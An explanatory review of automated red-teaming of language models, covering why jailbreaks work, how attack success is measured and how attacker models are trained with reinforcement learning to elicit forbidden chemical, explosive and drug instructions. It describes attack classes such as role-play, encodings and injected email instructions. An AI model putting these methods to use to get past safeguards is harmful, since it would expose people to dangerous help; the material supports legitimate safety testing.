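# Automated red-teaming with trained attacker models: how jailbreaks are found, and how rewards shape what is found

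## Jailbreaks, red-teaming and how success is counted

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets the model to give this help anyway. Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, ideally before anyone else exploits them. People first did this by hand, but since 2022 researchers have also used language models, some of them trained for the purpose. An attacker model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and a judge (a program, another model or sometimes a person) decides whether each answer counts as a success. During training, the judge's verdicts are the attacker's reward, so what the attacker finds depends heavily on what the judge counts as a success.

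### Why a refusing model can be talked round

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, on a much narrower set of examples, to refuse some requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two faults in this process.

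Wei and colleagues called one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow the user's instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can bring these objectives into conflict. Some jailbreaks include harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply that leave little room for a refusal. Instruction training makes the model likely to follow them, and once a reply has begun in a compliant tone, a sudden refusal would be unlikely in the pretraining text. When Wei and colleagues replaced the key wording in one such attack with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, which is decent evidence for this mechanism.

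The other fault is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of inputs than safety training does, so a model may be able to read and act on a request in an unusual encoding even though its safety training contained no examples of refusing such requests.

Wei and colleagues tried attacks built on these two ideas against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the leading models. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming and another 317 that GPT-4 generated. The attacks worked on all 32, and on more than 96% of the requests overall. They counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade the advice for quality or accuracy.

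Those models are obsolete, but the explanation has held up fairly well. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) notes that models with current safety training are still vulnerable to rewording and automated search, and cites experiments in which successful jailbreaks suppressed the internal signals associated with refusal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) finds much the same tension between continuing a text and refusing to. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists individually. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training objectives and safety training must cover each new ability. If they are right, patient searchers will keep finding jailbreaks, and the practical question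 is how much effort each one takes to find.

### Prompt injection is a different fault

Willison (2024), a programmer who did much to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions over those of its developer or user. For example, an assistant reading someone's email might find a message telling it to forward the inbox to a stranger. Forwarding email is an ordinary task, so refusal training may not apply, and the assistant fails by obeying the wrong party. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current models enforce no security boundary between a developer's instructions and untrusted content in the same prompt. An injection is direct when the user types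 it into the chat, and indirect when it is in material the model reads, such as a web page or a document.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections also seem to have different causes. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, not from the label attached to it. When they planted text written in the style of a model's own reasoning, 60% of their attacks on leading models succeeded, against a baseline near zero. They planted this text in users' prompts as well as in tool outputs, so jailbreaks and injections can share a technique even when the underlying faults differ.

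This affects how far the most impressive results generalise. The largest trained attacker on record is OpenAI's GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested it almost entirely on injections and acknowledge in *GPT-Red* that it has had less training on jailbreaks. Injections are also easier to score, because a program can check whether a file left the machine or a price changed, whereas deciding whether an answer would really help a poisoner takes judgement.

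### From crowdworkers to attacker models

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) distinguishes manual red-teaming, in which people write the prompts, from automated red-teaming, in which models or templates generate them. The two are easy to combine, since people can write a seed set of prompts and a model can generate more from it.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early record of manual red-teaming. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances to catch a bad one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks and reported success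 in about 35% of them.

Several difficulties in Anthropic's manual red-teaming study have reappeared in automated red-teaming. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 transcripts, and their ratings agreed poorly with the original attackers' (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, or 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no). About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Payment by the set rewarded reusing a template, and some workers did this, changing a word or two each time. Anthropic's staff, probing the models informally, found a class of role-play attacks that the published dataset lacks.

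Seven months before that study appeared, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had already described a way to automate the writing of attacks. At DeepMind, one language model generated questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive replies. The attacker had only a one-line prompt and no training for the task, and 3.7% of its half a million questions (18,444) drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues then also trained attackers.

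Automated methods have multiplied since then, and they differ in what changes as an attack improves. In string search, an optimisation program alters a piece of text, often a suffix that looks like gibberish, and keeps the changes that make the target more likely to comply. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). Wallace and colleagues note that such methods often need access to the target's internals, use many queries and transfer badly to new models. A prompted attacker is an ordinary language model instructed to write attacks. It can read the target's refusals and revise its prompts, but nothing carries over once the session ends. In a trained attacker, the results of past attempts change the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so it begins the next job with whatever skill it has gained. The literature does not always separate these types. *HarmBench*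 (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) groups prompted and trained attackers together as "LLM optimizers", a category that does not show what the training contributed.

Most trained attackers learn by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the judge scores the target's replies, and the training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts and similar ones more likely. This cycle then repeats. Perez and colleagues state the aim as maximising E[*r*(*x*, *y*)], the average score *r* over the attacker's prompts *x* and the target's replies *y*. This objective has no term for variety, and it measures harm only as well as *r* does.

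### One log, several success rates

Suppose a tester takes five forbidden requests, makes ten attempts at each, and records this (invented) log.

| Request | Attempts | Successes | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | role-play, twice |
| B | 10 | 1 | role-play |
| C | 10 | 1 | role-play |
| D | 10 | 1 | unusual encoding |
| E | 10 | 0 | nothing |

Success per attempt is 5 out of 50, or 10%. If each request is a test case and at least one success in ten attempts is enough, success per test case is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Both figures are accurate, so someone selling the attack could report 80% and the target's maker could report 10%. A more flexible measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. If the tries are drawn at random from the log, pass@1 is 10%, pass@5 is about 46% and pass@10 is 80%. The attacks found two distinct weaknesses, since role-play accounts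 for four of the five successes.

If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which grows quickly with *k*. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request with a 1% chance of success per try, which has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method had 392 responses per request to choose from and GCG had one. That study reported success rates of 89% for the first method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that the first method was more effective.

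Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent each request fifty times, at a setting that makes replies very random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% against the same model, though under a somewhat different judge. Many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent, which inflates both figures.

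Averages across requests can also mislead. A 20% success rate per attempt could mean that a fifth of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, in which case pass@50, the share of requests that succeed at least once in fifty tries, is also 20%. It could also mean that every request has a 20% chance on each try, in which case pass@50 is nearly 100%. Converting one measure to the other requires knowing how the successes are spread across requests.

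Which figure matters depends on who is using it. A criminal who can retry freely cares about pass@k at a large *k*. A developer cares about the number of distinct weaknesses, since one repair may fix a thousand copies of the same role-play. That number is also the hardest to establish, because somebody has to decide when two attacks are the same. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) separates the issue (a kind of harm), the example (a particular request) and the attack (the way of getting it answered), and a count of "findings" could refer to any of them.

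HarmBench was the best-known attempt to make success rates comparable. Mazeika and colleagues assembled 510 harmful behaviours and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. They also fixed settings that earlier papers had not standardised, such as the length of the target's reply, which alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. A "test case" in HarmBench is a single attacking prompt, so HarmBench's success rate is closer to the 10% in the example than to the 80%. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, count a test scenario as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. HarmBench is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

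### The judge's share of the result

The judge's errors affect all of these figures. For a single try, Chouldechova and colleagues give the average measured success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their illustration, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge wrongly passes more failures than it misses successes on the first system and does the reverse on the second.

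A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successes but also counts 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 2.9% and about two thirds of the recorded successes are false.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect directly by giving eight judges the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama models produced under GCG attack. The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. HarmBench's own classifier made Llama-2 look weaker, though that gap could be due to chance. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-3 look weaker, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A human annotator's labels gave the two models similar success rates, 4.2% and 5.0%. Those labels came from one person applying one written standard,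 so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

Part of the disagreement is over what harm means. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to the judge. The crudest judges search for stock phrases of refusal and count every other reply as a success. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car and notes that the story is false. A phrase-matching judge scores that reply as a successful attack, and an attacker model trained with such a judge would receive full reward for it.

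## How an attacker model is trained

An attacker model usually starts as an ordinary language model, often a small one. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) began with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion parameters, and trained it to attack two much larger open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. At the start, the attacker could write competently but had no particular skill at jailbreaking, and it had been through safety training itself.

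### One training step

At each step, the researchers give the attacker a written description of a forbidden behaviour, and the attacker writes a group of prompts meant to elicit it (64 in most of these runs). The target answers each prompt once, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 against a rubric. The update that follows changes only the attacker's weights. A 400-step run produces 25,600 prompts and cost Burzyński and colleagues about $50.

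The attacker is trained to maximise the judge's average score, E[*S*(*x*, *y*)], where *S* is the score for prompt *x* and the target's answer *y*. Perez and colleagues maximised the same kind of average, but here the score is for a named behaviour. The average covers the randomness of both the attacker and the target, so a prompt that works one time in ten scores about a tenth as much as one that always works. Training requires only the target's answers, so someone who can only send queries to a commercial model can still train an attacker against it.

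The scoring rubric largely determines what the attacker learns. Burzyński and colleagues gave an answer zero unless it addressed the exact request and was technically sound. An answer that met both conditions earned a sixth of the marks for each of six kinds of practical detail it contained. A separate check gave zero to any prompt that asked for fiction or already contained the answer. Without rules like these, the attacker could easily get high scores.

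### Comparing each prompt with its group

A score of 40 might be excellent against a stubborn target and poor against a weak one, so the training algorithm needs a baseline. Older methods train a second network, about as large as the attacker, to predict what score to expect. Most of the recent attackers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which does without the second network. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, GRPO estimates the baseline from the scores of the group itself. Each prompt gets an "advantage":

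*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The update makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how far one batch can move the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dropping the second network saves memory. It adds that GRPO is often run with far more samples per prompt than older methods, because the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others sampled for the same prompt.

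GRPO normally also penalises the attacker for diverging from the starting model. Training then maximises roughly the expected score minus β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how differently the trained and starting models would write, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps keep the prompts readable and discourages the attacker from producing odd text that happens to score well with the judge.

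Burzyński and colleagues varied β on a single behaviour, with three runs at each value. Final scores were similar for values from 0 to 1, but with no penalty (β = 0), two of the three runs became almost deterministic, a form of mode collapse. At β = 2, two of the three runs stalled before they reached the real target.

### When every score is zero

Suppose the attacker writes eight prompts and the target refuses them all. Every score is zero, so the mean and every advantage are also zero, and the attacker learns nothing from this group. The drift penalty, if it has any effect, pulls the attacker back towards the model it started as.

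If one of the eight prompts scores 80 and the other seven score 0, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 26.5. The successful prompt then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. One success is enough to give the update a direction. The advantages would be the same if the successful prompt had scored 8, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. This helps early in training, when a slightly informative answer may be the best available. But it also lets a single false positive from the judge in a group of failures change the weights as much as a real jailbreak would.

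If one prompt in 1,000 works, a group of 8 contains at least one success about 0.8% of the time (1 − 0.999⁸), and a group of 64 about 6% of the time. Larger groups help, but the number of queries rises just as fast. Against a well-defended target, the success rate can be much lower than one in 1,000. For their hardest tests, Burzyński and colleagues chose behaviours for which about 5,100 attempts each had produced no answer with full marks, which suggests a success rate below roughly one in 1,700.

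Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give a general formula for attacks that either succeed or fail. If each prompt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group of *K* prompts contains anything to learn from is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*

averaged over the training tasks. The last term covers groups in which every prompt succeeds. These are as useless as groups of failures, so a target can be too easy as well as too hard.

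Yin and colleagues trained attackers to write prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but the same reasoning applies. They used PISmith, a training method designed for scarce rewards, to train a four-billion-parameter attacker directly against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacker then had ten attempts at each of 560 test cases and succeeded at none. RL-Hammer, another method designed for scarce rewards, did no better. Both methods are built to learn as much as possible from rare successes, but here there were none to learn from.

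Teaching the attacker something before the trial and error begins can improve the odds. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) called their attackers "investigator models" because the models searched for hallucinations and other strange behaviour as well as jailbreaks. The paper's conference version describes the first stage as fitting a reverse model, which works back from a behaviour to prompts that might have caused it. The investigator then learned by reinforcement learning which of its prompts worked better, and a last stage pushed it towards strategies it had not yet used. Li and colleagues reported success on every request in a subset of AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, and a hallucination rate of 85%. Burzyński and colleagues adopted their framing, in which a trained model receives a description of a behaviour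 and returns prompts for it.

### Rewarding prompts that come close

A judge can't tell two refusals apart, even if one of the prompts nearly worked. In 2025 Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed a reward called the propensity bound that can distinguish them. On 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy criteria stated in ordinary language.

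The method needs a stand-in, meaning a version of the target that shows the behaviour more readily. The stand-in answers the attacker's prompt, and the judge scores that answer. The researchers then ask how probable the same answer would have been from the original target. Burzyński and colleagues write the reward as

λ*S*(*x*, *y*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)

where *p* is the probability of the answer under the original target, *q* is its probability under the stand-in that produced it, and λ sets the weight of the judge's score. The two logarithms act as a correction. If the original target would almost never have given the answer, the correction is large and negative.

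In a hypothetical example, two prompts are equally likely to draw the same top-scoring answer from the stand-in. The original target would give that answer to prompt A once in a billion tries and to prompt B once in a million. Anyone sampling the original target would see only refusals, and so have no reason to prefer either prompt. The propensity bound scores B higher by the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9, so the attacker can learn to write prompts like B, and then better ones, long before either prompt works.

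The name comes from a standard inequality. The reward, averaged over the stand-in's answers, can never exceed log E[exp(λ*S*)], where the expectation is taken over the original target's own answers. That quantity rises as the original target becomes more likely to give a high-scoring answer, so raising the average reward raises a lower bound on what the researchers care about. The method requires reading off the probability that the target assigns to a text it did not write, which is easy with open weights and often impossible through a commercial interface.

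### Starting with an easier target

Curriculum of Models, which Burzyński and colleagues published in October 2026, keeps the ordinary judge's score and changes the target. Training starts against a version of the target that rarely refuses. Once a group's mean score reaches 60, the attacker moves to a slightly more resistant version, and this repeats until it trains against the original. The default sequence has six versions. The score drops at each move and then recovers, but it seldom falls to zero because the steps are small.

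Burzyński and colleagues compared this curriculum with the propensity bound and with direct training against the original target. The requests were about making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. In one set of experiments, they trained a separate attacker for each behaviour, using four behaviours per target. They chose behaviours for which all untrained attempts on the original target had failed but the weakened version complied readily. That compliance shows that the original target was able to give the answer but refused to give it. Counting Gemma 4 with and without its reasoning mode separately, there were twelve settings, and they ran every method three times in each.

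In another set, they trained one attacker on eight behaviours together and tested it on 39 others not used in training. All tests used the unmodified targets. The table gives the average success rate per attempt, counting only answers that earned full marks as successes.

| Training | Target | Direct | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour (average of four) | Gemma 4, no reasoning | 0% | 2% | 16% |
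| One behaviour (average of four) | Gemma 4, reasoning | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| One behaviour (average of four) | gpt-oss-120b | 4% | under 0.1% | 45% |
| Eight behaviours, tested on 39 unseen | Gemma 4, no reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| Eight behaviours, tested on 39 unseen | gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all twelve single-behaviour settings, but its results varied widely. Against Gemma 4, its success rate ranged from under 1% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and some runs found nothing. Much of this is due to the strict pass mark. If four of the six kinds of detail had been enough to pass, the curriculum's success rate against Gemma 4 without reasoning would have been at least 78% on every behaviour, while direct training would still have scored zero on all of them. The figures for gpt-oss-120b are probably somewhat high,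 because the model judged its own answers and five other judges all graded them more strictly.

On the unseen behaviours the order reverses, and the propensity bound does better on both targets. Burzyński and colleagues were surprised that it had done so badly on single behaviours, and traced much of the problem to the attacker. Qwen3.5-9B often refuses to write attacks. In 40 of 48 single-behaviour runs with the propensity bound it never stopped refusing, and all 40 ended with a success rate of zero. In the runs with eight behaviours it always learned to write them.

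The formula suggests why an attacker might get stuck like this, though nobody has tested it. When the attacker refuses, its "prompt" gets the lowest possible score, but both versions of the target respond to it in much the same way, so the correction is close to zero. A real attack can get the highest score from the stand-in, but the correction can cancel all of it. Until the attacker finds prompts that the original target is at least inclined to answer, attacking earns no more reward than refusing.

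Refusal does not fully explain these failures. Burzyński and colleagues repeated one failed setting with an attacker already lightly trained not to refuse. Only one run in three found any jailbreaks, with a success rate of 7.8%. Using groups of 256 prompts did not help either, although those runs were shorter.

Training on a mixture of behaviours probably also helps because some forbidden requests are easier to get answered than others. An attacker that works on eight behaviours at once can earn its first rewards on the easy ones, then use what it learns on the hard ones, since all eight share one set of weights. Chowdhury and colleagues had called this a natural curriculum. The direct-training results fit this idea well. Against gpt-oss-120b, direct training almost always failed on single hard behaviours, yet it reached 56.4% on unseen behaviours after training on a mixture. Against Gemma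 4, where fewer requests are easy, two of the three direct runs on the mixture still had almost no success.

The single-behaviour experiments also favoured the curriculum, because Burzyński and colleagues picked behaviours on which sparse rewards would work worst. They also ran gpt-oss-120b on the four behaviours chosen for being hard to get from Gemma 4. Direct training did slightly better than the curriculum on three of them (86–91% against 81–88%) but failed completely on the fourth, where the curriculum reached 71%. The curriculum therefore seems worth the extra effort mainly when direct training cannot get started.

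The propensity bound may still work on a single behaviour. Burzyński and colleagues used a different stand-in and smaller groups than Chowdhury and colleagues had, and the method proved sensitive to its settings. Of the 17 settings they tried on one behaviour, two produced any jailbreaks and only one produced many. The evidence still favours the propensity bound for developers who want an attacker for a whole family of related requests, and the curriculum for those worried about a particular behaviour. Neither preference should be very firm, because there were only three runs per method and two targets.

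Both remedies assume that the researcher has the target's weights. Yin and colleagues instead built a curriculum from existing commercial models, which doesn't require them. After training against GPT-5 nano and then GPT-5.6 Luna, their attacker succeeded on 87.5% of the test cases against Luna within ten attempts. With GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-5 nano, it succeeded on 1.4%. When training went straight from GPT-5 nano to the more robust Terra, the success rate was 1.6%. Adding Luna between them raised it to 45.0%.

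Ordering the targets by difficulty is therefore not enough, because the attacker must already succeed occasionally against the next one. Yin and colleagues check this with little compute by freezing the attacker before each stage and measuring whether it ever succeeds. Burzyński and colleagues hit the same limit when they cut their sequence to a single intermediate version. All three runs advanced to the original target but then failed against it.

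Training against harder targets seems to produce a better attacker. The attacker trained up to Terra also worked on six models it had not been trained against, succeeding on between 21.8% and 95.4% of the test cases within ten attempts, while the untrained model had succeeded on almost none. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) likewise reports that training against a relatively strong target produced more effective attacks that transferred better to unseen models. This makes training runs harder to plan, because the most useful targets are also the least likely to yield a reward at the start. But a new target does not always need a new curriculum. Yin and colleagues trained the Terra attacker further against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 without building one, and raised its success rate within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%.

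### Goals that were absent from training

The 39 unseen behaviours in the curriculum experiments resembled the eight used in training, since all of them asked how to make something dangerous. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) set a harder test. They wanted an attacker that needed no further training to produce attacks for any goal stated in plain language, such as getting a model to write malware.

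In their pipeline, a larger model did most of the preparation. Given a description of a goal, it wrote specific examples of the goal, general ways to disguise such a request, and a rubric for judging whether an answer achieved the goal. Combining the examples and disguises produced about 36,000 training inputs. The attacker, an eight-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B, turned each input into an attack, and a judge applied the rubric. In the best-performing version, the reward was −0.2 if the output was too badly formatted to extract an attack from, 0 for a well-formed attack that failed, and 1 for one that succeeded. The penalty for bad formatting lets the attacker learn the format before any of its attacks succeed.

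Training raised the best attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the goals used in training, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on unseen goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals, a gain of about 17 percentage points.

The gap is hard to interpret because the two kinds of goal had different judges. For the unseen goals, Padmakumar and colleagues used detectors from garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner. These are mostly small programs that look for particular patterns, so they can miss a success that takes an unexpected form. On some unseen goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero because the larger model had rewritten the goal so freely that the attacks no longer targeted what the detector checked. A test that is tougher or checks for the wrong thing would lower both attackers' scores and could shrink the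 measured gain from training.

The attacker also seems to have specialised. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on familiar goals, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier, and Padmakumar and colleagues suspect overfitting after the first pass. The results suggest that an attacker can learn something general about wording a request so that a model complies, but that much of what it learns is specific to the goals it practised on.

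### Learning during the attack

All the attackers described so far stop learning once training ends. If one fails on a request, it can only sample more prompts from the same distribution, or reread its failed attempts and try to improve on them. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses test-time training (TTT), which keeps updating the attacker's weights during the attack. The attacker writes a small group of prompts for one request, receives scores, takes one training step and writes the next group, until it has made 120 attempts. It then returns to its original weights before starting the next request.

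For comparison, Hu and colleagues gave the same attacker 120 attempts with its weights frozen. Averaged over three kinds of attacker and four targets, the frozen attackers broke 55.9% of HarmBench requests and the learning ones broke 72.4%. Learning helped in all twelve combinations, by 9 to 23 percentage points. One of the three attackers had already been trained to jailbreak with reinforcement learning, and it improved too, so learning during the attempts adds something that earlier training had not. Of the requests that a frozen attacker failed to break in 120 attempts, the learning version broke between 23% and 69%, depending on the combination. In the one case where Hu and colleagues allowed many more attempts, the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many to match the learning one.

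Red-TTT makes so few attempts per request that sparse reward is a severe problem, and it deals with this mainly by giving partial credit. Its reward combines a classifier's confidence that the answer fulfils the request, ratings of how specific and convincing the answer is, and a small bonus for any engagement. Prompts that stray from the original request lose most of the partial credit.

Hu and colleagues also changed how GRPO weights the prompts in a group. GRPO raises the average score, but a person trying to break one request needs only one prompt that works. Suppose eight prompts score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3. Under GRPO, the best prompt has an advantage of about +2.3 and the three mediocre ones about +0.3 each, so training also pushes the attacker partly towards mediocre prompts. Red-TTT uses exponential weights, which favour the highest-scoring prompts more strongly. With moderately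 steep weights, the best prompt in this example gets about +0.81 and the mediocre ones about −0.11, nearly as low as the failures. The weights grow steeper from round to round, so the early rounds explore more broadly.

Without this change, learning gave almost no benefit. In tests with one attacker and one target, the full method succeeded on 66% of requests, compared with 49% for the frozen attacker and 50% for the method with GRPO's usual weighting. Removing the store of the best earlier prompts, which Red-TTT mixes into each update, lowered the full method's success rate to 46%. The method is evidently sensitive to these choices, and someone who tried test-time training with standard settings might well have concluded that it does not work.

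The drift penalty did even more damage, and Hu and colleagues found no successes when they included one. Moderate penalties did no harm in the curriculum experiments, most likely because those attackers had more time to train. An attacker with 400 training steps can change slowly and still succeed, but one with only a handful of updates has to move far from its starting point in each. Resetting the weights after each request also makes drift less dangerous, because it erases any bad behavior the attacker has learned.

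The headline figure may overstate the attacker's success. The classifier that supplied part of the reward also helped decide which attacks had succeeded, so the attacker may have learned to exploit its mistakes. Hu and colleagues had a different judge re-score answers under two other rubrics, and the learning attacker stayed ahead. The budget of 120 prompts also excludes the computing needed to update the weights, which is modest for a seven-billion-parameter attacker but would be much larger for a bigger one.

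The reset also has a drawback, because an attacker that has just found a weakness must rediscover it on the next request. In one test of GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues instead let the attacker carry lessons from one task to the next and choose which task to attack. Hu and colleagues reset theirs so that each result would measure what an attacker can learn from a single request, and they suggest carrying the learning over as a natural extension.

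## Training attackers to find varied jailbreaks

An attacker model rewarded only for success tends to repeat the same jailbreak. Once it finds a kind of prompt that works, training makes it more likely to write that kind and less likely to try others. Researchers call this mode collapse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker model uses two strategies. Its role-play prompts succeed 60% of the time. Its translation prompts succeed only 10% of the time, but would also reach 60% with enough training. Ten role-play prompts produce six successes on average, while nine role-play prompts and one translation prompt produce 5.5. GRPO, which scores each prompt relative to its group, gives the translation prompt in the mixed group an average advantage of about −0.9 and each role-play prompt about +0.1. Every update makes translation prompts rarer, so the attacker never gets enough training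 on them to reach 60%.

Even when two strategies work equally well, the attacker may end up using only one. Any mixture of them earns the same average reward, so the objective doesn't stop the attacker from drifting towards one by chance.

Perez and colleagues (2022) tried to keep their attackers' questions varied. In one method, they put successful questions back into the attacker's prompt as examples, drawing a different random handful each time. In another, they trained an attacker to imitate successful questions, but stopped after one pass through the data to preserve variety. For attackers trained by reinforcement learning, they suggested a heavier drift penalty. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found that a heavier penalty increases variety but considerably reduces the number of successful attacks.

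### Early remedies

Hong and colleagues paid the attacker for novelty as well as success. Their objective is the average of

*R*(*y*) − β × KL − λ log π(*x*) + Σ *w*ᵢ*B*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *R* is the harm score of the target's reply and β × KL is the usual drift penalty. The λ term rewards randomness, since log π(*x*) is very negative for a prompt that the attacker was unlikely to write. The bonuses *B*ᵢ compare the new prompt with every earlier one. One bonus, based on a measure called SelfBLEU, falls as the new prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts. The other uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts and are similar for texts on similar subjects. This bonus falls as the new prompt's embedding gets closer to those of earlier prompts. In the two-strategy example, a bonus of more than 0.5 would make translation the better choice, and the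 bonus would shrink as the attacker wrote more translation prompts.

Hong and colleagues used an attacker with only 137 million parameters against two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B. It found more successful prompts, and more varied ones, than plain reinforcement learning did. Raising the randomness of the attacker's sampling helped much less. They then attacked LLaMA2-7b-chat, which had given no toxic replies in its developers' own test, and found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier judged toxic. That count is somewhat suspect, because at least some of the novelty came from finding new classifier mistakes. The four examples in the paper's main text are innocent questions that Llama 2 answered with strange denials. In one, it insisted that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier put the probability that this was toxic at 51%.

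Novelty bonuses also proved hard to tune. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right weights may depend on the model and the task. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding prompts for differing in meaning from earlier ones encourages variety at first but works less well as training goes on.

A different approach, from 2024, abandons the aim of maximising reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. The loss for a prompt *x* is

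(log *Z* + log *p*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

where *p*(*x*) is the attacker's probability of writing the prompt and *Z* is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every prompt only when *p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*, so a prompt with half the reward should appear half as often. The reward combines the judge's score, raised to the power 1/β, with a measure of how natural the prompt is.

The choice of β strongly affects how varied the attacker's prompts are. If the judge scores two equally natural prompts at 0.6 and 0.1, an attacker trained with β = 1 should write the higher-scoring one six times as often. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million to one, which is mode collapse again. To address this, Lee and colleagues added a second stage that takes little compute. They kept every prompt from training that passed a threshold for harm and naturalness, then trained a fresh copy of the attacker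 to imitate them all equally.

In one test, researchers trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on ten other models. The attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning produced almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked 98% of the time on Gemma and 91% on Mistral 7B, but never on the other nine models. The novelty-bonus attacker found nothing that worked on any model. The GFlowNet attacker succeeded on Gemma with 12% of its prompts after the first stage of training and 85% after the second. On the other ten models, its success rate ranged from 23% to 77%. Variety is useful here because an attacker with many methods is more likely to have one that works on an unfamiliar target.

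*DiveR-CT* reasonably objects that matching probabilities to rewards, as GFlowNets do, does not push the attacker towards kinds of attack it has never tried. The method therefore spreads effort well among known strategies but may not find new ones. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) has since revised the loss to make training more stable.

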